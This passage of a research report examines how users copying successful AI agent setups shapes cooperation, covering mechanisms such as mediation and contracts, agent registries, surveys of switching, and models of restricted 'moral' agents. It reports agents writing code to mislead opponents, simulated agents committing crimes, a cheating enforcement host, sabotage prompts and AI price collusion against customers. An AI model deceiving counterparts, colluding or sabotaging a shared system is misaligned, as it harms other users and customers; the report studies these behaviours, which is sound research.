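This is much worse than the 91% that groups of four achieved in the May resource game. The group sizes are almost the same, but the models that wrote the May programs knew the exact rules in advance, while Guo and colleagues' agents had to learn both the rules and each other's habits during play. Guo and colleagues also tested each line-up on only three random versions of each game. Even so, the orchard results are a reason to doubt that small groups of capable agents will preserve a shared resource when they do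 not know in advance how it recovers.

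## Rules and institutions that change which agents succeed

Copying spreads whichever setup earns more, so a rule that changes what agents earn can change which setups spread. In the public goods game, contributors gain share if defectors are fined more than their usual advantage of 1 − k/n. With k = 2, the fine must exceed 0.5 units in groups of four and 0.97 in groups of 64. This works even if users copy the top earners and don't care about anyone else. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models institutions in the same way, adding a fixed amount to each strategy's payoff and leaving the replicator equation unchanged.

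The fine must be larger if defectors often escape it. If the institution catches one defection in five, the fine must exceed 4.8 units to make defecting worse than contributing in a group of 64. That is nearly five times what an agent could have contributed.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model had to maximise its own points, which amounts to a Selfish attitude.

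The models played four social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The public goods game has three players and k = 1.5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest in the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player who keeps the returns on an investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Two sellers who ask 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by asking 4, and this undercutting can continue down to 2.

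The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show how each mechanism works. Under repetition, the same two agents play another round with a probability of 80%, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Suppose an agent's partner is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects. The agent earns an average of 10 points if it keeps cooperating, but only 7 if it always defects (3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four). In a large population of conditional cooperators and constant defectors, copying increases the cooperators' share once more than 25% of users have them.

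Under reputation, agents change partners every round but see what their new partner did before. An agent that defects gains 1 point at once, then loses 1 in every later round in which a stranger refuses to cooperate with it. This deters defection only if strangers punish on each other's behalf, and an agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record. Tewolde and colleagues tested a short record, which covered the partner's last three rounds, and a longer one that also covered the history of the partner's earlier opponents, which makes it easier to tell punishment from exploitation.

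A mediator is a neutral program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. Everyone knows its plan in advance, for example to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. Two agents that delegate get 2 points each. If one delegates and the other defects, both get 1, the same as if both had defected without a mediator. An agent therefore never loses by delegating instead of defecting, and gains if its partner delegates too. Because delegating isn't risky in the first round, it spreads through copying however few users start with it.

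A contract adds payments between the agents. Suppose both agents sign a contract that requires a defector to pay the other agent 2 points. If only one defects, it ends up with 1 point and the other with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each ends up with 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

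The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on the proposals. Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational agents can sustain full cooperation under each of the four mechanisms, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not guarantee a good outcome.

### What the models did

In one-shot games without a mechanism, the newer models defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time. In the public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated only about 20% of the time.

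| Mechanism | All four games | All four games, after selection | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation, short record | 32% | – | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | – | 36% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 84% | 88% |

*Average payoffs, where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation. The last two columns show results before selection.*

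Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition achieved 59% of the possible gain when agents kept the same partners, but changing partners cut this to 32% or less, even though agents could see each other's records. One reason is that the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. The longer record gave worse results, whereas Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game cooperated more when they saw further back. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories poorly.

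Cooperation was harder in the three-player public goods game than in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma under every mechanism except contracts, though the games also differ in other ways. Mediation may have suffered because the models agreed unanimously on a mediator less often in the public goods game than in the other games. By contrast, 94% of the contracts they proposed for the public goods game made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

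Contracts can divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude would have earned 1 point if everyone had defected. Its result varied widely between the three repetitions, so it may not be typical, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

### Why selection helped

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-performing models by running the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of all six models. Without a mechanism, selection reduced the already small gain from cooperation from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. They could not run the calculation for reputation because it needs a table of payoffs between models, which they could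 not draw up when partners changed constantly.

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earned the least and lost ground because it cooperated with models that exploited it. It also earned the least and lost ground under mediation, because it often failed to delegate and so missed the benefits of cooperation. Selection removed lower-earning models, and the rules determined whether those were the cooperators or the defectors.

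An agent's early earnings could also be a poor guide to its later earnings. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-highest earner at the start and the second-lowest at the end. A user who copied it early would have done badly once the other models' shares changed.

These results are compatible with the Selfish equilibria that Willis and colleagues found. Their games already repeated for 20 rounds, which sustained a good deal of cooperation in groups of four but almost none in groups of 64. Tewolde and colleagues studied games with at most three players, so their results do not show what would happen with 64. Their simulation also left out mutation and kept each model's payoff against every other fixed, so no user could try a new way to exploit the rules.

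### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can also avoid the risk of cooperating first if they read each other's programs before they play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models understand programs well enough to do this. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted which ones would cooperate for ten rounds with an agent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

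In the main experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote ten successive programs, seeing their opponent's previous version each time. Their first programs inspected the opponent's code most, while later ones relied more on how the opponent had behaved. Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, and some wrote code mainly to mislead them, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

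Readable code doesn't by itself favour agents with cooperative instructions. As described earlier, selection favoured the honest agents from only some starting mixes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and not at all in the Coin Game. The experiment had only two players and assumed that each agent ran the program it had shown. On a shared server, somebody would have to verify that every agent did so.

### What large, anonymous groups would need

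Mediation becomes much weaker in large groups if it needs everyone to take part. Suppose a mediator for the public goods game, with k = 2, contributes only if all n agents delegate. Delegating agents gain 1 unit if everyone delegates and lose nothing otherwise. If half the users delegate, the expected gain is 0.125 units in groups of four and practically zero in groups of 64. Even if 90% delegate, the expected gain in groups of 64 is only about 0.001 units, too little to outweigh even the rare mutation in the May experiment. Contracts that need every signature have the same problem, as do programs that contribute only after reading that all the others will.

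A mediator that requires fewer agents to delegate encourages free-riding. For example, if it contributes when at least half of the 64 agents have delegated, and 40 do, those 40 get 1.25 units each and the 24 that stay out get 2.25 each. Users who compare payoffs will copy the agents that stay out.

The operator of a shared server can avoid this by making the rules a condition of access. Nobody can then benefit without accepting the rules, and no group has to agree unanimously. A fine of 1 unit would make contributing the more profitable choice in a group of any size, if the operator knows who defected and can collect the fine.

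Rewarding agents for past honesty first requires lasting identities. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects and takes a new name after every round earns 3 points from each partner that trusts newcomers, while an honest agent earns 2. The honest agent therefore does better only if each new name takes away more than 1 point.

Existing registries do little to prevent this. ERC-8004, for example, is a proposed standard for listing AI agents and their ratings on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), it gives an agent a registry identity but not a lasting economic one. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) adds that an entry does not show that an agent has a separate operator, so one person could run many agents. Registered identities can also be transferred, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), so a buyer could take over an agent's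 good reputation.

An agent can have a lasting identity without the public knowing who is behind it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that hides this information from all the businesses involved but lets a legally authorised body obtain it.

Records have to be reliable too. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that ratings in ERC-8004 registries rarely include evidence that any interaction took place. A single top rating could lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, and submitting one typically cost about five cents on Ethereum. A user who chose the agent with the best rating might therefore be choosing the one with the most purchased ratings.

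Accurate records have no effect unless someone acts on them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town in which agents running on Grok could steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings. Signing every action did not change the amount of crime when nothing used the signatures. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. Rules that blocked crimes before they took effect reduced crime to zero.

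In one study of a simulated town, punishment did not reform offenders. Half of the sanctions were followed by another crime from the same agent within about an hour of simulated time. A single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this finding is mostly about that agent. The town also had no users choosing between agents. In models of copying, where users do choose, a sanction can work without changing the agent's behaviour if it reduces the user's payoff enough that the user, or others who might have copied the setup, choose a different one.

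Who enforces the rules also matters. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this with agents from three organisations. A central host prevented all crime while it was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own organisation's agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented both problems in ten runs. The researchers helped to design the system they tested, and the agents had no way to attack it, so real opponents could be harder to stop.

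Enforcement also costs money, and paying for it is itself a social dilemma. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier models, paid enforcement rarely emerged in very large populations because people left the cost to others. In its own model, a fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for enforcement, can help paid enforcement emerge. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most participants chose to pay a third party to punish rather than do it themselves, if the third party also punished those who cooperated but did not pay.

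### Rules compared in a simulated market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested seven sets of rules in a market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated.

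| Rule added to the market | Honest agents' total payoff, compared with no added rule |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | +29% |
| Agents can drop and choose trading partners | +12% |
| Automatic monitor with fines and suspensions | +7% |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | −9% |
| Court that charges a fee for complaints | −30% |
| Agents can pay to punish others | −43% |

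Mediation again did well, and it cost nothing to use. Contracts did much worse than in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. Agents rejected many proposals or let them lapse, and they breached 21% of the contracts that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without any added rule. Agents left punishment to others and rarely used the court, which charged for each complaint and fined agents for invalid ones.

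The market without added rules did fairly well because agents traded repeatedly with seven to nine neighbours and could see how each partner had behaved. Honest agents therefore gained little from a contract, which still took effort. The same rules might help more when agents trade with strangers.

Ng and Shen also wrote six increasingly elaborate prompts for agents that tried to undermine the mediated market. The most effective one reduced honest agents' payoffs by 13%, partly by spreading suspicions that nobody could check. But the first prompt raised payoffs by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade these agents brought. They ran each condition only once, so changes of this size, and the smaller differences in the table, could also be due to chance.

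### When cooperation harms outsiders

Welfare efficiency counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers ask the highest price. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, selection led to this outcome under repetition, mediation and contracts, and each seller earned 5 points, compared with 2 without a mechanism. The sellers gained at their customers' expense, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion.

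*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses mathematically how stable collusion is when some sellers do not use an AI agent. N sellers with no costs repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. Suppose every agent charges 1 until someone undercuts, and charges 1/N from then on. While the agents collude, they share the customers and earn 1/N each per round. A seller that undercuts them earns more in that round, but can earn no more than about 1/N a round afterwards. Over many rounds this one-time gain is negligible, so a far-sighted agent has almost no reason to undercut.

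A person who sets prices by hand may not look that far ahead. Collina and colleagues assume that such a seller tries different prices and, over time, earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rivals. This seller soon undercuts the others, and in the example with N sellers the market price falls to about 1/N. More elaborate threats can keep the price somewhat higher. But if the seller had earned no more than the median profit, the price still falls to within a constant factor of (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.056 for 100.

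The price falls further when more sellers set prices by hand. With M such sellers, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), regardless of how the agents behave. This limit is 0.74 for two sellers and 0.09 for five.

Collina and colleagues did not model copying, but in the example the seller who undercuts wins almost all the sales. Users who copied the top earner would undercut too, and the price would fall further, as it did in Vega-Redondo's market. Large groups and users who copy whoever earns most destroy cooperation in a public goods game, but here they would protect customers.

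Despite this protection, the price can stay close to 1 if the seller with the highest profit is the one who switches to pricing by hand. It can also stay there with any number of sellers if the AI agents know who sets prices by hand and choose new strategies in response. Collina and colleagues expect agents to become better at adapting in this way. They also cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents.

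## Do users choose agents by copying successful peers? Models and evidence up to late 2026

The models in this report mostly assume that users copy whoever earns more. For this to hold, users must be able to see how well others are doing, attribute that success to the agent rather than luck, find out which model and instruction the other person uses, and switch easily. They must also care only about payoff when choosing an agent. The experiments described so far simulate the copying, so evidence about real users has to come from surveys, usage data and studies designed for other purposes.

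### Copying what others use

In early 2026 Microsoft offered tens of thousands of its engineers AI coding agents that run from the command line. To study who tried one of them, GitHub Copilot CLI, the Microsoft researchers Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva compared engineers whose coworkers had recently used it with engineers whose coworkers had not (*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, 2026). An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews had used it. LeadDev reports a 216% increase for use among colleagues who shared the same manager's manager. If an engineer would otherwise have had a 10% chance of trying the tool, these increases would raise that chance to about 15% and 26%, respectively.

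This looks like imitation, but not necessarily of successful peers, because engineers could find out that coworkers used the tool without knowing what they gained from it. Colleagues also do similar work and hear the same announcements, which could explain part of the pattern. According to LeadDev, first use is social, while continued use depends on how well the tool fits a person's work. Yet engineers whose reviewers used the tool were also more likely to keep using it.

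People may not know how common a tool is. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students at a liberal arts college estimated, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. Individual estimates varied widely, and groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates. The researchers could not tell whether beliefs about peers influenced use or the other way round.

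Copying what is common can have quite different results from copying what earns more. In the public goods game with k = 2, suppose users adopt the majority choice among three random people in a fifth of their decisions, and follow the Fermi rule in the rest, with β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Agents that always contribute then gain users once more than 75% of users have them in groups of four, or 83% in groups of 64, even though they still earn less than defectors. If they start with under half the users, copying the majority tends to reduce their share. Conformity can therefore protect existing cooperation, but it makes it harder for cooperation to start.

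Recommendations come closer to the models' assumptions, because people usually recommend what has worked for them. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active users of AI chat tools in late 2025 and asked how much various factors had mattered in choosing each tool. DeepSeek users rated word of mouth highest, at 4.02 out of 5, while ChatGPT users rated interface design highest.

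### Noticing a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell that their agent got them a worse deal. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then traded with each other without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference until they completed a survey about the results.

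Opus did better than Haiku. In the mixed markets, its users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

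The test was also easier than the choice most users face. Participants saw their own results from all four markets, whereas a user who judges an agent by a colleague's success has to allow for differences in what each was selling and how much each wanted to sell it.

Poor judgement would slow selection but would not necessarily stop it. If users really preferred the better agent by 17 to 11 whenever they compared two, that agent would grow from 10% to 90% of a large population in about 20 rounds of comparison. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, large groups had poor outcomes even at β = 0.25, when users barely responded to payoffs. But if people cannot see a difference, which agent spreads depends on chance and fashion.

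The instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. With so few participants, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The market was also not a social dilemma, so we can't infer from this result whether a Selfish attitude would benefit users on a crowded server.

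Users may find it easier to copy a peer's model than the peer's attitude. A colleague can easily name the model but may not remember the exact instruction or want to share it. Standards for identifying agents do not yet solve this problem. The Agent2Agent protocol, for example, requires each agent to provide a card with its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave. If people copy only models and keep their own instructions, imitation cannot spread a Selfish attitude, though it can still spread the models that serve selfish users best.

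### Switching, loyalty and using several models

Awan and colleagues got complete answers about usage from 170 people, of whom 82.4% had used at least two chat tools in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three. These users evidently found it easy to try a rival. But Awan and colleagues recruited people through technology forums and professional networks, and most of them used AI every day, so the general public may switch less.

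Loyalty was noticeable even in this group. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who started with another tool. Habit may explain the gap, or people may stay with a tool because it suits them. When asked about a 25% price rise, 43.5% of ChatGPT's paying users said they would keep their plan and 20.3% said they would move to a competitor. The rest said they would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools.

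Usage data show a similar pattern. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) analysed three months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps reach hundreds of models. Demand for new models jumped on release and levelled off within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competing models did not visibly change. Customers apparently upgraded within a model family more than they switched companies. Claude also stayed popular even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggests that customers may value qualities that benchmarks miss, or may stay because of branding or because a model works well with their tools.

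The share of apps that use several models depends on which apps are counted. All four popular apps that Fradkin examined used several. A year later, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of all applications on OpenRouter had used two or more models in the latest month. This may be because popular apps have many users with different tastes, while a small app may need only one model.

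Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that some groups of early users stay with a model far longer than those who arrive later. Most of these researchers work for OpenRouter, which has a commercial interest in the subject. If early users stay because a model suits their needs, they may stop comparing it with others, and then only some users would be open to copying a successful peer.

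Many people never deliberately choose an assistant. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that 37% of people who used an assistant built into their phone used Google Assistant, and attributes this to it being the default on Android devices. A phone maker that changes its default can move more users at once than imitation can. But preferences do shift within months. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, the share of US generative AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while Gemini's share rose by 6.8 points. ChatGPT still led with 33.7%.

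The imitation models assume each user has one setup, but someone with several agents could choose a different setup for each task. They might use a cooperative agent on a server shared by four colleagues and a selfish one on a public service. Selfish setups could then take over in large groups without displacing cooperative ones in small groups.

### What people ask their agents to do

Users care about more than measurable results. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 26 people rated their reasons for choosing Grok, and its content policy came first. It is harder to tell whether people also care about how their agents treat others.

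One experiment suggests that delegation can make people more considerate. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) had people face a social dilemma involving self-driving cars. Participants cooperated more when they programmed the car in advance than when they made each decision themselves. De Melo and colleagues argue that planning ahead makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

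Other forms of delegation have the opposite effect. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people could delegate a task to a machine. People asked for more dishonesty when they could state a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

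The two results are compatible if the form of the instruction matters. Someone who programs what a car should do in a given situation has to spell out any selfish act, whereas someone who tells an agent to maximise profit can leave the dishonest part unsaid. The attitudes in Willis and colleagues' experiments resemble general goals, so Köbis and colleagues' finding probably better predicts what users of such agents would ask for.

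People may also want others to behave better than they do. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) asked people about cars that would sacrifice their passengers if this saved more lives overall. Participants approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers at all costs. They formed this preference without seeing a neighbour do well. Selfish attitudes might be common from the start, whereas Willis and colleagues started with equal numbers of users on each side.

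### An agent that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu let people choose an agent according to their own values, then ask how those values fare over time. Strangers meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The payoffs here are the same as in the two-player experiments: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

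Some people are selfish and care only about points. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Suppose this satisfaction, b, is worth 3 points. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting a cooperator. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

If a conditional cooperator believes that the stranger will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is above 1/2. Ao and Wu call this threshold κ. With R for the points from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator, it is

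κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S).

Selfish people always defect, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they cannot expect enough cooperation and everyone defects.

Ao and Wu then add a choice of agent:

1. Each person picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one, which can do either.
2. Each sees which agent the other has picked.
3. Anyone with an unrestricted agent decides whether it cooperates.

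A conditional cooperator with an unrestricted agent will cooperate with a moral AI, because the moral AI is certain to cooperate. A selfish person will exploit it. The first conditional cooperator to adopt the moral AI therefore gains 5 when meeting another conditional cooperator, since mutual defection worth 1 becomes mutual cooperation worth 6. Against a selfish person, the adopter loses 1. Adoption is worthwhile if conditional cooperators make up more than (P − S)/(R + b − S) of the population, which is 1/6 here. When their share is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI makes cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

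Selfish people never adopt the moral AI, and not every conditional cooperator does. If every conditional cooperator adopted it, only selfish people would have unrestricted agents. A conditional cooperator could then switch to an unrestricted agent, still cooperate with every moral AI, and avoid exploitation by the selfish. The table shows the results of Ao and Wu's formulas.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with the moral AI | Average points, conditional cooperators | Average points, selfish people |
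|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, everyone averages more than the 1 point they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more points slowly become more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline, and demand for the moral AI declines with them. The process stops when the share of conditional cooperators reaches 1/6, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again.

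Without the moral AI, a population that starts with 40% conditional cooperators keeps them, but they all defect. With the moral AI, people cooperate for a while, but everyone eventually defects and only 17% of the population are conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu do not specify how fast preferences change, so the period of cooperation could be long.

People who copied each other's agents might abandon the moral AI sooner. When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the moral AI's users earn 1.20 points, compared with 1.56 for conditional cooperators with unrestricted agents and 2.12 for selfish people. The moral AI's users keep it because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but people who compared only points would have a reason to switch.

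### Visibility, leaks and the right to refuse

In one of their three changes to the model, Ao and Wu let people see each other's choice of agent only some of the time. A moral AI then receives less cooperation but is just as easy to exploit. When people see these choices 50% of the time, conditional cooperators stop adopting the moral AI once their share falls to 33% instead of 17%. More of them survive because the moral AI disappears earlier.

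Restrictions that sometimes fail have the opposite effect. If the moral AI's restriction fails 10% of the time, its user may defect when it does. Others still cooperate with the AI because it is reliable enough, and its user sometimes avoids or even profits from a bad encounter. The moral AI stays attractive until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%, so selection against conditional cooperators lasts longer. These results hold only when visibility is fairly high and failures are rare.

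The right to refuse an interaction makes the largest difference. If everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with unrestricted agents, all earn 3 points and selection against conditional cooperators stops. Selfish people comply because otherwise they would have nobody to trade with. Refusal does not guarantee this outcome, because other equilibria still favour selfish people. If refusing is worth half a point, such equilibria can exist even when conditional cooperators make up only 8% of the population.

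In this model each pair meets at random and only once, so cooperators cannot retaliate or build a reputation. Retaliation and reputation could both protect users of a moral AI in longer relationships, as retaliation did in the two-player experiments.

### Learning, checking and choosing preferences

Users could learn from their own experience instead of copying. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who asked competing models factual questions. After each answer, a user's preference for that model changed depending on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for 100 steps, then a seventh joined for another 100.

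The strongest model, Qwen3, received 57.8% of questions in the second half when it had been there from the start, but 36% when it joined late. Its share would have been 28.9% if users had divided their questions in proportion to the models' benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that a newcomer struggles in a market that a few models already dominate. Their second example supports this less well, because DeepSeek V3.2, an average model, received about the same share of questions in the second half whether it joined late (12%) or had been there from the start (11.6%). Kim and colleagues report only one simulation of each case.

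In a social dilemma, learning from experience would avoid some of the damage that copying does. In the earlier example with k = 3, where two users ruin each other by copying, a defector who learned from experience would notice that their own payoff had fallen and have a reason to go back to cooperating. Learning doesn't give this protection when defecting raises a user's own payoff, as it does with k = 2 and four or more agents.

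Bashir and colleagues assume copying by the Fermi rule, but their users choose how much to trust a developer. A user can always adopt the AI system, never adopt it, or check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. In two other strategies, the user checks every round at first, then only occasionally after a run of safe behaviour in one strategy or unsafe behaviour in the other. Developers choose whether to pay for safety, and those that do not may face a penalty.

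In the long run, users either reject unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems widely or adopt safe systems widely. Safe systems are widely adopted when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking costs little enough that users still do it at least occasionally. In the examples, a safe system gives its user 4 units a round, and an unsafe one loses the user 0.8. If each check costs 0.1, a user who always checks earns more over ten rounds than one who never checks only when fewer than 86% of developers are safe. That threshold falls to 31% if each check costs 0.5. If each check costs 1, the user who always checks never earns more.

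This creates a dilemma for users. Once most developers are safe, users who never check get the highest payoffs and others copy them, which gives developers less reason to stay safe. With a low penalty and a checking cost of 0.5, trust and safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, adoption collapsed. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) makes the related argument that careless delegation can suit each individual while lowering shared standards of accuracy.

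Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe what they call a preference selection game, in which users strategically choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. A user often does better with an agent that is less eager to reach agreement. If everyone chooses such an agent, the result could be a race to the bottom in which agents fail to make deals that would have benefited both sides.

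Suppose two agents bargain over 10 units. Soft agents accept an even split, while tough ones insist on 7. A tough agent gets 7 from a soft one and leaves it 3, but two tough agents reach no deal and get nothing. Tough agents do better than soft ones while fewer than 40% of users have them, and worse above that. Whether users copy successful peers or calculate their best choice, about 40% end up with tough agents. At that point, 16% of negotiations fail and users average 4.2 units, instead of the 5 they would get if every agent were soft.

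Hadfield and Koh also point out that the value of an agent depends on what others buy. Agents of one type might work especially well with each other, while another type might succeed by exploiting them. A user who copies a successful peer may therefore find that the peer's agent worked only because few people had it.

### Limits built in by developers

Developers could make agents take account of collective welfare whatever their users ask for. They already set some such limits. According to Ao and Wu, OpenAI has platform-level rules that users cannot override, Anthropic combines fixed constraints with adjustable behaviour, and Google always blocks certain core harms. xAI emphasizes user control more. A limit for social dilemmas would have to cover much milder acts, such as sending too many requests to a shared server.

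Users may leave for less restricted agents. In the public goods game with k = 2 and groups of 64, an agent that always contributes lowers its user's payoff by 0.97 units a round, no matter how many other agents have the same limit. Hendrycks similarly expected restricted systems to lose because they have fewer options. In Ao and Wu's model, the restriction attracts users at first. But this depends on a visible commitment changing how a partner responds, and one visible cooperator among 64 agents changes very little.

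Survey evidence on whether restrictions drive people away is mixed. In Awan and colleagues' survey, excessive refusals and filtering were the second most common complaint, after false answers, with 26 of 170 responses. These complaints were mostly about ChatGPT and Claude, yet those two tools had the highest average satisfaction, at about 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for Grok. Users can evidently dislike a restriction and stay. The complaints also concerned refusals that got in the user's own way, such as blocked creative writing, rather than limits that protected other people.

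How much the user loses depends on how the limit is designed. A developer could build in conditional cooperation instead. Among agents that always defect, such an agent loses 0.97 units only once, or about 0.05 units a round over 20 rounds. Participants in Project Deal did not notice much larger differences, so few users might leave over a loss this small. In groups of 64, however, strict conditional cooperators spread only once about 95% of users have them, and only very large providers acting together could reach that share.

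A large provider has its own reason to require its agents to contribute. If its agents make up a share s of a group, every unit they contribute returns ks units to its own customers. Making them all contribute therefore benefits those customers as a whole if s is greater than 1/k, which is half the group when k = 2 and a third when k = 3. But anyone in the same group with an unrestricted agent still earns a full unit more than they do. Customers could therefore leave even though the requirement makes them better off, and each departure would bring s closer to 1/k, where the requirement stops benefiting the provider's customers as a whole.

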